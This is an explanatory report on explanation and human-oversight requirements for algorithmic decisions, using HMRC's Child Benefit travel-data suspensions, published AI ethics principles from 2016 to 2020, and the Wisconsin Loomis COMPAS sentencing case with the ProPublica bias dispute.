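# Explanation and Human Oversight Requirements for AI in Law and Other High-Stakes Decisions

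## What explanation and human oversight mean in high-stakes decisions

Courts, banks, employers, welfare offices and hospitals use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to help them make decisions about people. A high-stakes decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a sentence, a loan refusal, a hiring decision or a diagnosis. Legislators and expert bodies want both explanation and human oversight when a system contributes to such a decision. An explanation is an account, in terms the recipient can use, of how the system works or why it gave a particular output. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring the system and intervening to prevent harm, and the person assigned to do it is the overseer. The two demands depend on each other because an overseer can hardly correct an output without knowing the basis for it, and an explanation does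 little for a person if nobody has the power to change the decision.

### A stopped benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Claimants must be responsible for a child and, with some exceptions, present and ordinarily resident in the UK. Some move abroad without telling HMRC. After a pilot in 2024, HMRC began acting in August 2025 on matches between its list of claimants and airline passenger data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. When the data suggested a claimant had been away for twelve weeks or more, HMRC immediately suspended payments and wrote to ask for proof of residence. By October it had done this to 23,794 claimants, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

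The passenger data record an intention to travel, so they include people who missed or cancelled their flights. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a mother whom the data placed on a flight, though she never checked in because she was in hospital with sepsis. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that about 23,700 cases had been closed by late July 2026. About 14,400 of those claimants proved to be eligible.

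To correct the mistake, the mother needs to know which flight the data show, which condition of the benefit HMRC thinks she fails, and what would count as proof. She also needs time and, preferably, her benefit payments in the meantime. HMRC asked claimants for a school letter, bank statements, a summary from their doctor, and return tickets, which a person who never left would not have. Claimants whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested.

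The official handling her case needs to know how the travel data can be wrong, a second source to check them against, and the authority to let a payment continue. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate these decisions and that each suspension relied on a manual step by staff. In the pilot, experienced staff first searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the search too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. A person therefore still handled each flagged case before the suspension, but without the main record that could have shown the flag to be misleading.

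An auditor, who examines the system and the organisation using it, needs to see who decided what and how the decisions turned out. The National Audit Office found gaps in this information. HMRC had named no single senior owner for the exercise. At a workshop in May 2025, staff agreed, without a formal risk assessment, to drop the early payroll search. The period the Home Office searched for absences had grown from twelve months to five years, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. HMRC also could not work out the average time payments had taken to resume.

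According to the National Audit Office, the flag came from comparing two sets of records, a method very different from a modern AI model. The claimant's position is much the same either way, although a learned model can be much harder to explain. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, deliberately covers systems built on fixed rules as well as AI in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

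### Transparency, explanation and justification

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, whether or not the recipient can understand it. HMRC would be transparent if it published its matching code, even if the mother learned nothing from it. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) treats explanation as a further step, in which someone turns the information into a form that people can understand. The amount of detail needed depends on the recipient's expertise and how much time they have.

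A justification, unlike an explanation, gives the reasons that make a decision right under the applicable rules. Those reasons may differ from what caused the system's output. The legal test for Child Benefit is residence, but a missing return flight triggered the enquiry. A letter telling a claimant that the data show a departure and no return could accurately explain the flag without justifying an end to the benefit, since a person can live in the UK and have a faulty flight record. An official could also write a legally sound justification for an output that the system reached on a different basis.

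Explanations can also cover either how a whole algorithm functions, which Beaudouin and colleagues call "global", or one particular decision, which they call "local". A global explanation may be a user's manual that describes the training data and known weaknesses. A local one may list the main factors in a decision and their weights, or let the person test what would happen if some fact were different. French law on government algorithms is unusually exact about local explanations. It requires the authority to disclose how and how much the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weights in the individual case, and the operations carried out.

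Northern Ireland shows why a claimant may need both local and global explanations. People who flew out from there and returned through Ireland, over the land border, appeared in the flight data never to have come back. A local explanation would tell such a claimant only that the data contain no return flight, which is true but of little help. A global explanation would show that the system has no data on land border crossings, so other people must have the same problem. Many did, as Marks reported that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants into whom HMRC opened enquiries were eligible.

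### Three forms of oversight

Human oversight usually takes one of three forms, which differ in how closely a person is involved in each decision. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) describes them using the same names as the 2019 guidelines from the EU's expert group on AI. With a human in the loop, a person approves or changes each decision before it takes effect, like a physician who reviews a suggested diagnosis. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system as it runs and steps in when something goes wrong; the paper's example is an operator watching an autonomous vehicle remotely. With a human in command, a person decides whether, when and how to use the system.

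HMRC's exercise had some element of all three kinds of oversight. Caseworkers handled each suspension. Managers watched the volume of calls from claimants, which rose relative to open enquiries from early October 2025. HMRC recognised the problem around the middle of the month, but its busiest week was the one beginning 20 October, with 5,240 new enquiries, and it did not stop opening enquiries until the end of October. Above them, a cross-government board had reviewed the pilot and recommended a wider rollout. HMRC did not tell the board that the payroll search was moving, and the rules did not require it to, so the board based its recommendation on results from a somewhat different process.

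A person in the loop is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The bias is strongest when the system appears to know more than its user or when time is short. The EDPS argues that if an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this tendency.

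People may also approve an algorithm's output without real review for reasons other than automation bias. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, little training, and local managers who in some cases discouraged or prohibited overrides. Teaching advisers about cognitive bias would have done little where managers prohibited overrides. The National Audit Office did not look at individual claims handled by HMRC's temporary staff, so its evidence does not show whether they trusted the flags too much or had no other information to weigh against them.

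### Reasons for the two demands, and the main objections

One reason for explanation and human oversight is respect for the person. Kowald and colleagues connect oversight with autonomy and dignity, on the view that people should keep control over the substantial parts of their lives and be able to question a system that affects them. This reason applies even when the decision is correct, since someone who has lost entitlement to a benefit may still reasonably expect to be told why.

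Explanation also gives people a chance to contest a decision, and this argument for it has the most legal support. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, governments' duty to explain comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process in the United States and from the right to challenge administrative decisions in Europe. Both require that individuals and courts be able to understand the reasons for a decision and rerun it to test for errors. Their American example is a 2017 federal case in which Houston's teachers challenged the algorithm used to evaluate them.

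Explanation and oversight also help detect errors. A system with good average accuracy can still perform badly for one group, as with the Northern Ireland claimants, and an explanation can expose this weakness before or after the system goes into use. An overseer can catch an individual mistake before it does damage. This benefit does not require the affected person to learn anything, so a system can give engineers the explanation they want without giving the claimant one.

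Finally, explanation and oversight both help establish who is responsible for an outcome. An explanation lets an investigator trace the outcome to a choice someone made, and a named overseer is accountable for carrying out a duty. The EDPS warns organisations not to put a person into the process to deflect accountability for what the system does.

The main objection to explanation is that it can make a model less accurate, expose trade secrets or help people cheat the system. Beaudouin and colleagues expect the benefits often to outweigh these drawbacks for high-impact decisions, but they want the two weighed in each case. The main objection to human oversight is that people can make the results worse, either by accepting the system's suggestions blindly or by rejecting them on principle, as France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), points out.

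### Duties older than machine learning

Lawmakers were imposing duties of this kind half a century ago. The US Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement from the lender, which must contain the "specific reasons" for the refusal. Congress already had statistical scoring in mind, since the same Act lets lenders consider age through an "empirically derived credit system" if it is "demonstrably and statistically sound". The duty to give specific reasons remained in the US Code (2021) in the same words.

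France passed its law on computing, files and liberties on 6 January 1978. CNIL, which applies the law, called it the foundation of its work in its report for 1980 and 1981. The EU's current rights concerning automated decisions descend from French law of that period. *Amendement N° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which a parliamentary committee adopted for the 1978 law forty years later, barred courts from basing any decision that assesses a person's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality. Other decisions with legal effects may not rest on such processing alone, but they may use a machine's assessment as one input among several.

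### From a principle to evidence that it works

The principle of respect for autonomy is too general to show a caseworker how to handle a file. Somebody has to turn the principle into a requirement and the requirement into a concrete measure, then collect evidence that the measure works. The table sets out HMRC's pilot in that order, although HMRC did not present it this way.

| Step | What it settles | In the Child Benefit pilot |
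|---|---|---|
| Principle | What to protect | People keep control over decisions that stop a family's money |
| Requirement | What must hold in every case | Travel data alone never settle whether someone lives in the UK |
| Measure | Who does what, and when | Experienced staff search payroll records before opening an enquiry |
| Evidence | Whether the measure does its job | The share of eligible claimants whom the search clears before their payments stop |

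Organisations tend to be better at the first three steps than at the last. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests indicators for the last step, such as the rate at which overseers detect errors and how often they override the system. It also suggests auditing a fixed sample of decision logs, for example 10%, and planting artificial anomalies to see whether operators notice them. An override rate means little by itself, because staff who override 13% of outputs may be catching every error or overriding at random.

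HMRC's figures allow a rough version of the better test. In the pilot, HMRC investigated 4,183 matches, and the payroll search cleared 527 of them. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants, of whom 1,411 turned out to be eligible. If everyone the search cleared was also eligible, it identified about 27% of the eligible people among the matches, and the other 73% lost their payments for a time. HMRC judged the pilot by the share of enquiries that ended in a finding of ineligibility, which was 61%, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. By that measure, the pilot clearly succeeded at finding people who should not have had the money, but the measure did not cover how well the pilot protected eligible claimants. HMRC had no direct measures or targets for claimants' experience.

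During the rollout, HMRC searched only after suspending payments. In late October 2025 it brought back a simplified version of the search, which cleared 5,327 claimants, or 22% of those suspended. Most of these families would presumably have kept their payments if HMRC had searched first. The number may slightly overstate how well the search works, because the simplified version was less rigorous than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant.

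Since March 2026 HMRC has again searched the payroll records first, and claimants have at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. Marks reported that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, against 39% in the first rollout. It is early to compare the two rates because HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by then. Ineligible cases took longest to close in the first rollout, so the share could well rise. Marks did not say how many eligible families had lost payments under the new process, so it is unclear whether the extra month protects them.

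## Principles written by workshops and expert committees, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, many groups of researchers, engineers and official advisers wrote principles for the responsible use of AI. Their documents had no legal force, but several dealt directly with explanation and oversight in serious decisions, and some of their phrases later appeared in standards that governments adopted.

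### The Dagstuhl principles of 2016

Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, hosted a research seminar from 17 to 22 July 2016. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Data, Responsibly* (2016) lists 39 participants, including computer scientists, social scientists, data journalists and people active in government policy. The seminar report by Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues (2016) includes one working group's draft of seven principles for people who build decision-making algorithms.

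The group later cut the list to five, leaving out privacy and experiments on people because it thought other documents covered them well. Nicholas Diakopoulos, Sorelle Friedler and eleven colleagues signed the final version, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*. All thirteen had attended the seminar. Eleven worked at universities or colleges, one at Microsoft and one at Google.

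The principles start from the premise that a human is always ultimately responsible, so "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. Responsibility requires a way for outsiders to seek redress and an internal role for someone who fixes problems promptly. Explainability requires developers to be able to explain decisions, and the data behind them, to end users and other stakeholders in non-technical terms. Accuracy requires finding, logging and describing the sources of error. Auditability requires developers to disclose enough for third parties to probe and criticise the algorithm. Fairness rules out discriminatory or unjust effects across demographic groups.

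None of the five requires a person to review a decision before it takes effect. Two members of the group wrote, in an article excerpted by the online digest The Living Library, that every system needs "a person with the authority" to deal with its harmful effects. They meant redress and the internal power to make changes, not legal liability. This is closest to having a human in command, since the person answers for the whole system.

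The social impact statement turns the principles into questions and tasks. Developers write it at the design stage, revisit it before and after launch, and publish it when the system goes live. Diakopoulos and colleagues want it to name the person responsible and specify who can order changes. They also tell developers to check a random sample of their data by hand and publish the error rate, calculate error rates separately for different groups, and consider a model that people can interpret directly.

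A second working group at the seminar discussed what an explanation is for. It listed eight possible audiences, including developers, consumers, regulators and competitors. The possible goals included showing how the algorithm works, telling people how to get a better result next time, and making the recipient "not feel bad about the decision". The last goal could easily conflict with the others, because a soothing explanation need not be accurate or useful. The group also wanted explanations to be both complete and minimal. A rule-based system can come close to this by showing only the rules that produced the decision. For models without such rules, the group suggested naming the attributes that contributed most, although this gives an incomplete explanation.

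### Judicial transparency at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised a conference at Asilomar, California, in early January 2017. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre that took part, called it a sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. Before the conference, the organisers drew up a list of principles from existing reports and surveyed the participants. Small groups then rewrote the list, sometimes producing rival versions of one principle, and everyone voted on each version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), at least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 final principles.

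Under Principle 8 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), any involvement of an autonomous system in a judicial decision should come with "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority".

The principle does not specify who must find the explanation "satisfactory". A defendant wants to know which facts counted against them and whether those facts are right. An appeal court needs to know whether the judge relied on something the law forbids, and a statistician would ask about error rates. One explanation will rarely serve all three. Although the principle is titled "judicial transparency", it does not entitle the defendant to see the explanation, so a court could arguably comply by showing it only to an official.

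The explanation must also be auditable, so an auditor must be able to compare it with what the system actually did. Someone has to keep the inputs, the output and the version of the model used. The wording does not assign this work to either the court or the supplier.

"Competent" can mean skilled or, in law, having jurisdiction. An audit that could change a criminal sentence needs both skill and jurisdiction, but an appeal court may lack the statistical skill and an outside expert may lack the power to act. The principle does not give the authority power to overturn the decision or require a person to be involved before it is made.

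Its scope is also debatable. "Any involvement" seems to cover a risk score that a judge treats as one factor among many, but a supplier could argue that a score the judge is free to ignore does not come from an "autonomous system". Two other Asilomar principles help a little. Under principle 7, it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm, and under principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI systems.

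### The standard the law sets for people

Later in 2017, a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center specified in more detail what counts as a satisfactory explanation. The group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists met more than a dozen times and set out its conclusions in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017). It recommended holding AI systems, for the time being, to a standard of explanation similar to the one the law sets for humans. Decision-makers could then not use a machine to avoid explaining their decisions, and developers would not have to build explanations that no law requires.

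The group thought an explanation should show how far a particular input influenced the output. It should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

The group also described three conditions for society to expect an explanation. The decision must affect someone other than the person who made it, there must be some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there must be some reason to suspect an error. These conditions are matters of degree, so a serious injury may justify an explanation even when there is less reason to suspect an error.

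US law applies these ideas unevenly. A judge can usually rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation but must explain a criminal sentence, so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake. A jury never has to explain whom it believed. Government agencies must publicly justify a new policy, but courts reviewing their individual decisions normally assume those decisions are correct unless there is evidence against them.

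The condition that there must be reason to suspect an error fits poorly with the view that people deserve reasons out of respect. It also requires explanations in fewer cases than the American credit law of 1976, which entitles refused applicants to reasons whether or not they suspect anything. Someone who doesn't know how a system works may have no grounds for suspicion until the decision is explained. The group partly allows for this by accepting distrust of the decision-maker as grounds for suspicion, particularly where the stakes are high and the decision-maker could profit at others' expense.

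Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind are usually feasible even for a system whose inner workings are secret or hard to follow, because an investigator can change one input at a time and watch the output. A separate explanation system produces a simple rule for a particular application. The rule is faithful around that case if it gives the same prediction as the original system, both for that application and for slightly altered versions of it. If, according to the rule, a loan was refused because the applicant's income was below £30,000, the investigator can raise the income on the form to £31,000 and see whether the system now approves the loan. A regulator could measure how often such rules hold, and could require them to hold in a certain share of cases or only in certain contexts.

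This differs from the explanations people usually give in law. A judge's reasons are largely a justification, and nobody can rerun the judge's decision with one fact changed. The group notes that humans are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards. An explanation of a machine's output can therefore meet a stricter test of what caused the output, though meeting that test does not show whether the cause was a good reason.

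The approach also requires designers to plan ahead. A doctor can often reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis when a patient sues, but an AI system can do so only if its designers stored the necessary data. Designers also have to know in advance which human concepts will matter. If nobody recorded applicants' ages, an investigator cannot find out which other data served as proxies for age. The group therefore wants the law to let designers collect sensitive data for such tests and to bar the rest of the organisation from using them.

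Requiring explanations has drawbacks, which the group would accept only in some cases. It would accept a slightly less accurate loan system if that made it possible to verify that the system does not discriminate, but it would not require a toaster to explain when the bread is ready. Statistics are sometimes better than explanations at detecting discrimination, since certain kinds appear only across many decisions, but they cannot establish whether a particular applicant was wrongly refused.

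### Effectiveness and competence in legal systems

An explanation of how a tool reached its output does not show that the tool works, or that the lawyer or judge knows how to use it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, covered these points in a chapter on law in *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in early 2019. A committee under Nicolas Economou, the head of a company that searches for evidence in large collections of documents, produced the chapter. Economou summarised it in *Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems* for a workshop in Montréal that June.

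The committee settled on four principles for the whole legal system, in any country, intending each to be necessary and all four together to be sufficient for "informed trust". Effectiveness requires published evidence, from sound methods and valid data, that a system achieves its purpose. Competence concerns the people who operate the system. Economou pointed out that surgeons and pilots must meet strict standards before they start work, but no such standards existed for operators of AI in legal systems, where a person's liberty may be at stake. Accountability requires that responsibility can be divided among everyone involved, from the designers to those who buy, run and test the system. Transparency gives people access to the information they need to understand why the system behaved as it did in a specific case, or how it would behave in a hypothetical one.

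Evidence of effectiveness could justify either adopting or rejecting a tool, and the committee worried as much about uninformed avoidance of AI as about uninformed use. The committee was much less definite about transparency. It said effective transparency would ensure that "appropriate information is disclosed to the appropriate stakeholders to meet appropriate information needs", balanced against privacy, security and intellectual property. A defendant and a software company would probably disagree about which information, stakeholders and needs are appropriate. The IEEE planned to develop standards and certificates so that judges and purchasers could check a supplier's claims, and the Council of Europe launched its own certification project for AI in courts.

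### The EU expert group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group had 52 members from universities, industry and civil society (Umeå University, *Expert Group presents draft ethics guidelines on AI*). It published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on them, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, 2019, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*).

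The guidelines start from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. From these the group derived seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Oversight follows mainly from respect for autonomy, and explanation mainly from explicability, which the group tied to a person's ability to contest a decision.

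The wording on explanation is fairly strong at first. When an AI system significantly affects someone's life, it should be possible to demand "a suitable explanation" of how it decides. PANELFIT, a European research project on the ethics and law of information technology, reproduces this requirement in its guidelines. The explanation should be timely and suit the recipient's expertise. The organisation should also be able to explain how much the system influences its decisions and why it uses the system at all, so the requirement covers managers' choices as well as the software's calculations.

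The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence made an exception for "black box" cases, accepting that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a given output. According to Pratesi and Straccia in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, these cases may need other measures, such as tracing the data, allowing audits and being open about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The need for an explanation grows with the harm an error could do, but the group did not rule out unexplainable models even for the gravest decisions.

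The Harvard group was more optimistic about black boxes because it required less of an explanation. A person can change an applicant's income and observe the result without knowing the model's internal steps. The method works less well when the inputs are, for example, pixels in an image, which do not correspond to facts a person could name and change. A lender whose form has twenty labelled fields would therefore have a weak claim to the exception, while the maker of a system that reads medical scans would have a better one.

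The guidelines came with a draft checklist. The group tested it from June to December 2019 through questionnaires and fifty in-depth interviews with companies. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The finished version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), appeared on 17 July 2020. An organisation first marks whether its system has a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. It then answers questions such as these:

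- Have the overseers "been given specific training on how to exercise oversight?"
- Is there a "'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation"?
- Are there procedures to keep end users from relying too much on the system?
- "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?"
- Does the organisation keep surveying users to learn whether they understand the decisions?

These questions are more practical than the principles behind them, but they have gaps. Both questions on explainability mention only users, although elsewhere in the list the group distinguishes users from "subjects", the people a system affects. In HMRC's Child Benefit exercise, the users would most naturally be the caseworkers, so HMRC could have answered yes to both questions without telling the mother in hospital anything. That would fall short of the requirement in the group's own introduction to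 these questions that the people affected must, as far as possible, receive an explanation they understand.

The list's oversight questions do not cover whether overseers have enough time or how many errors they catch. An employment office could report that it had trained its advisers even if it then discouraged them from overriding the algorithm. The list is voluntary, and organisations may use whichever parts they find relevant. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

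### Too vague to fail?

Critics say such principles are so vague that nobody can violate them. Wolfgang Nejdl, a computer scientist from Hannover, raised this problem at the Dagstuhl seminar itself, in a short talk that Abiteboul and colleagues summarise. He said that one could write five principles for big data as general guidelines, but not as effective constraints, because applications were too diverse and their aims conflicted too often.

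The documents support this to some extent. They rely heavily on words such as "satisfactory", "suitable" and "appropriate", and the Dagstuhl group deliberately left some of its terms "under-specified" so that they would apply widely. The need for agreement probably encourages vague wording, since people who disagree about what a defendant should see can all vote for a "satisfactory" explanation. At Asilomar, 90% of participants had to agree on each principle. Dozens of other organisations published AI principles in the same years, and they use words like "transparency" to mean quite different things.

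HMRC had not adopted any of these documents, but its exercise can be used to test them. HMRC could have met the Dagstuhl principle of explainability by telling claimants in one plain sentence that the data showed a departure and no return. It could have claimed to have a "human in the loop", because staff handled every suspension. It would have found the social impact statement harder to complete, because it had no single senior owner to name. Calculating separate error rates for different groups would quite likely have exposed the problem with the land border, if HMRC had included Northern Ireland as a group. The use of temporary staff would also have been questionable under the IEEE's principle of competence.

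Critics are right that most of the one-line principles are vague, but some of the accompanying tasks, such as naming a responsible person or publishing an error rate, are specific enough that an organisation can clearly fail to do them. However, no organisation was required to carry out these tasks.

More precise wording would not answer every criticism. The satirical paper *A Mulching Proposal* (2019) imagines an algorithm that selects elderly people to be processed into food, then improves it until it is fair, accountable and transparent, though still monstrous. The paper criticizes the habit of judging how a system decides without asking whether anyone should build it. Some of the documents leave room for that question. The EU expert group's definition of a human in command includes the power to decide not to use AI in a particular situation, but the group gives little guidance on when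 to do so.

Defenders can reply that vague principles made firmer rules easier to write later. For explanation, the best evidence of this comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member governments adopted AI principles in 2019. According to the current commentary to the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, an organisation explaining an outcome may provide the main factors, the determinant factors, or the reason why "similar-looking circumstances generated a different outcome". These are the Harvard group's three questions in almost the same words. The OECD also wants people harmed by an output to get the information they need to challenge it, which fills the gap in the EU checklist.

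But the OECD's principles also kept the qualifications. They are not binding, they call for an account of the factors and logic only "where feasible and useful", and the commentary lists the three answers as things an organisation "may consider" giving. The defenders have a better case on oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems that correspond to the expert group's questions about a stop button and about relying too much on the system.

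## A sentencing court and a secret risk score: State v. Loomis

In July 2016, four days before the Dagstuhl seminar opened, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge may use a score that nobody in the courtroom could fully explain when sentencing someone. The score came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), commercial software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, now called Equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret.

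### The defendant and his score

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, two of the five charges against him. The other three were dismissed but "read in", which let the judge consider them at sentencing.

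The judge ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS used information from Loomis's criminal file and an interview to score his risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning from the Department of Corrections that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in "the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

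Loomis could see his scores and his answers to 21 questions, such as how often he had been arrested (12 times). He could therefore correct a wrong answer but could not find out how much each answer counted. Northpointe's guide for practitioners said only that the scores rest largely on criminal history, with limited use of facts such as criminal associates and substance abuse.

The judge knew little more. David Thompson, an expert for the defence, testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The parties also disagreed about how the software used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared him with other men.

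Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process in three ways. It violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, he said, because he could not check its accuracy without the formula. It violated his right to an individual sentence because it drew on data about groups. It also violated his right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender. His best precedent was *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge imposed a death sentence partly because of a report the defence never saw.

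### What the court allowed

The court unanimously rejected all three arguments. Unlike Gardner, Loomis had the same report as the judge, and he could dispute his answers or argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The court thought that considering gender made the predictions more accurate, but it did not establish how COMPAS considers gender.

Under the ruling, a judge may consider the scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and when setting the conditions of supervision. A judge may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they cannot be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any background report containing COMPAS scores must set out these limits and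 give five warnings:

- Trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
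- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help the Department of Corrections decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Permitted and forbidden uses of the score are hard to tell apart. For many offenders the alternative to community supervision is prison, so a judge who counts a high score against supervision also counts it in favour of prison. Loomis's judge arguably did this when ruling out probation. The court accepted this use of the score because the judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" the scores but not "rely" on them.

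The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so his case set no national rule. States had already adopted different rules by 2016. Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessment results at sentencing, while Louisiana allowed some courts to use them. Indiana's supreme court had encouraged such tools in 2010 but, like Wisconsin's, did not want them to determine the length of a sentence. In practice, the scores remain advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of mostly US research, describes a system in which a human always makes the final decision.

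### Warnings in place of an explanation

The five warnings caution judges about the score but do not explain it. They are all about COMPAS in general, not Loomis. The Harvard working group wanted an explanation to answer several questions, and Loomis got an answer to only one, about the main factors, and it was rough. He did not learn whether having six arrests instead of twelve would have lowered his score.

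The warnings also contain no figures, so a judge who reads that COMPAS may overestimate minority offenders' risk cannot tell whether to treat a score of eight as a seven or a four.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but would also have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would have been hard, since by her account the justices repeatedly asked both sides at the hearing how COMPAS works and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," and she had dissented when it refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy.

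A judge's discretion is human oversight in the formal sense, since the judge can disregard the score, but the judge has little basis for deciding when to do so. The Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't account for. The court expects judges to use similar discretion, but they can't easily correct for an omission they don't know about. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. Many judges may not know that they have to factor it in themselves.

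An appeal adds only a weak check. The Wisconsin court learned how the score had affected Loomis's sentence mainly from a statement the judge made after Loomis challenged the sentence. The statement may well have been accurate, but the court had no direct way to test it.

### The dispute over racial bias

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a test of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where judges use it mainly to decide on pretrial release. Reporters compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with public records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above four as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants were rated higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared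 with 28% of black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a high score indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending for both races. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of black defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the product, but that it looks very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

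*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified an error in how ProPublica built its dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the figures Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the error rates ProPublica emphasised.

Both sides could be right because they were dividing by different numbers. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had high scores, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people with high scores reoffended. The two measures conflict whenever the groups have different base rates, or shares of people who reoffend. The table shows two invented groups with base rates of 50% and 40%, close to the 51% for black and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. In each group the tool flags 60% of future reoffenders, and 60% of its flags are correct.

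| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 240 |
| Other people the tool flags | 200 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 300 of 500 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 600 (27%) |

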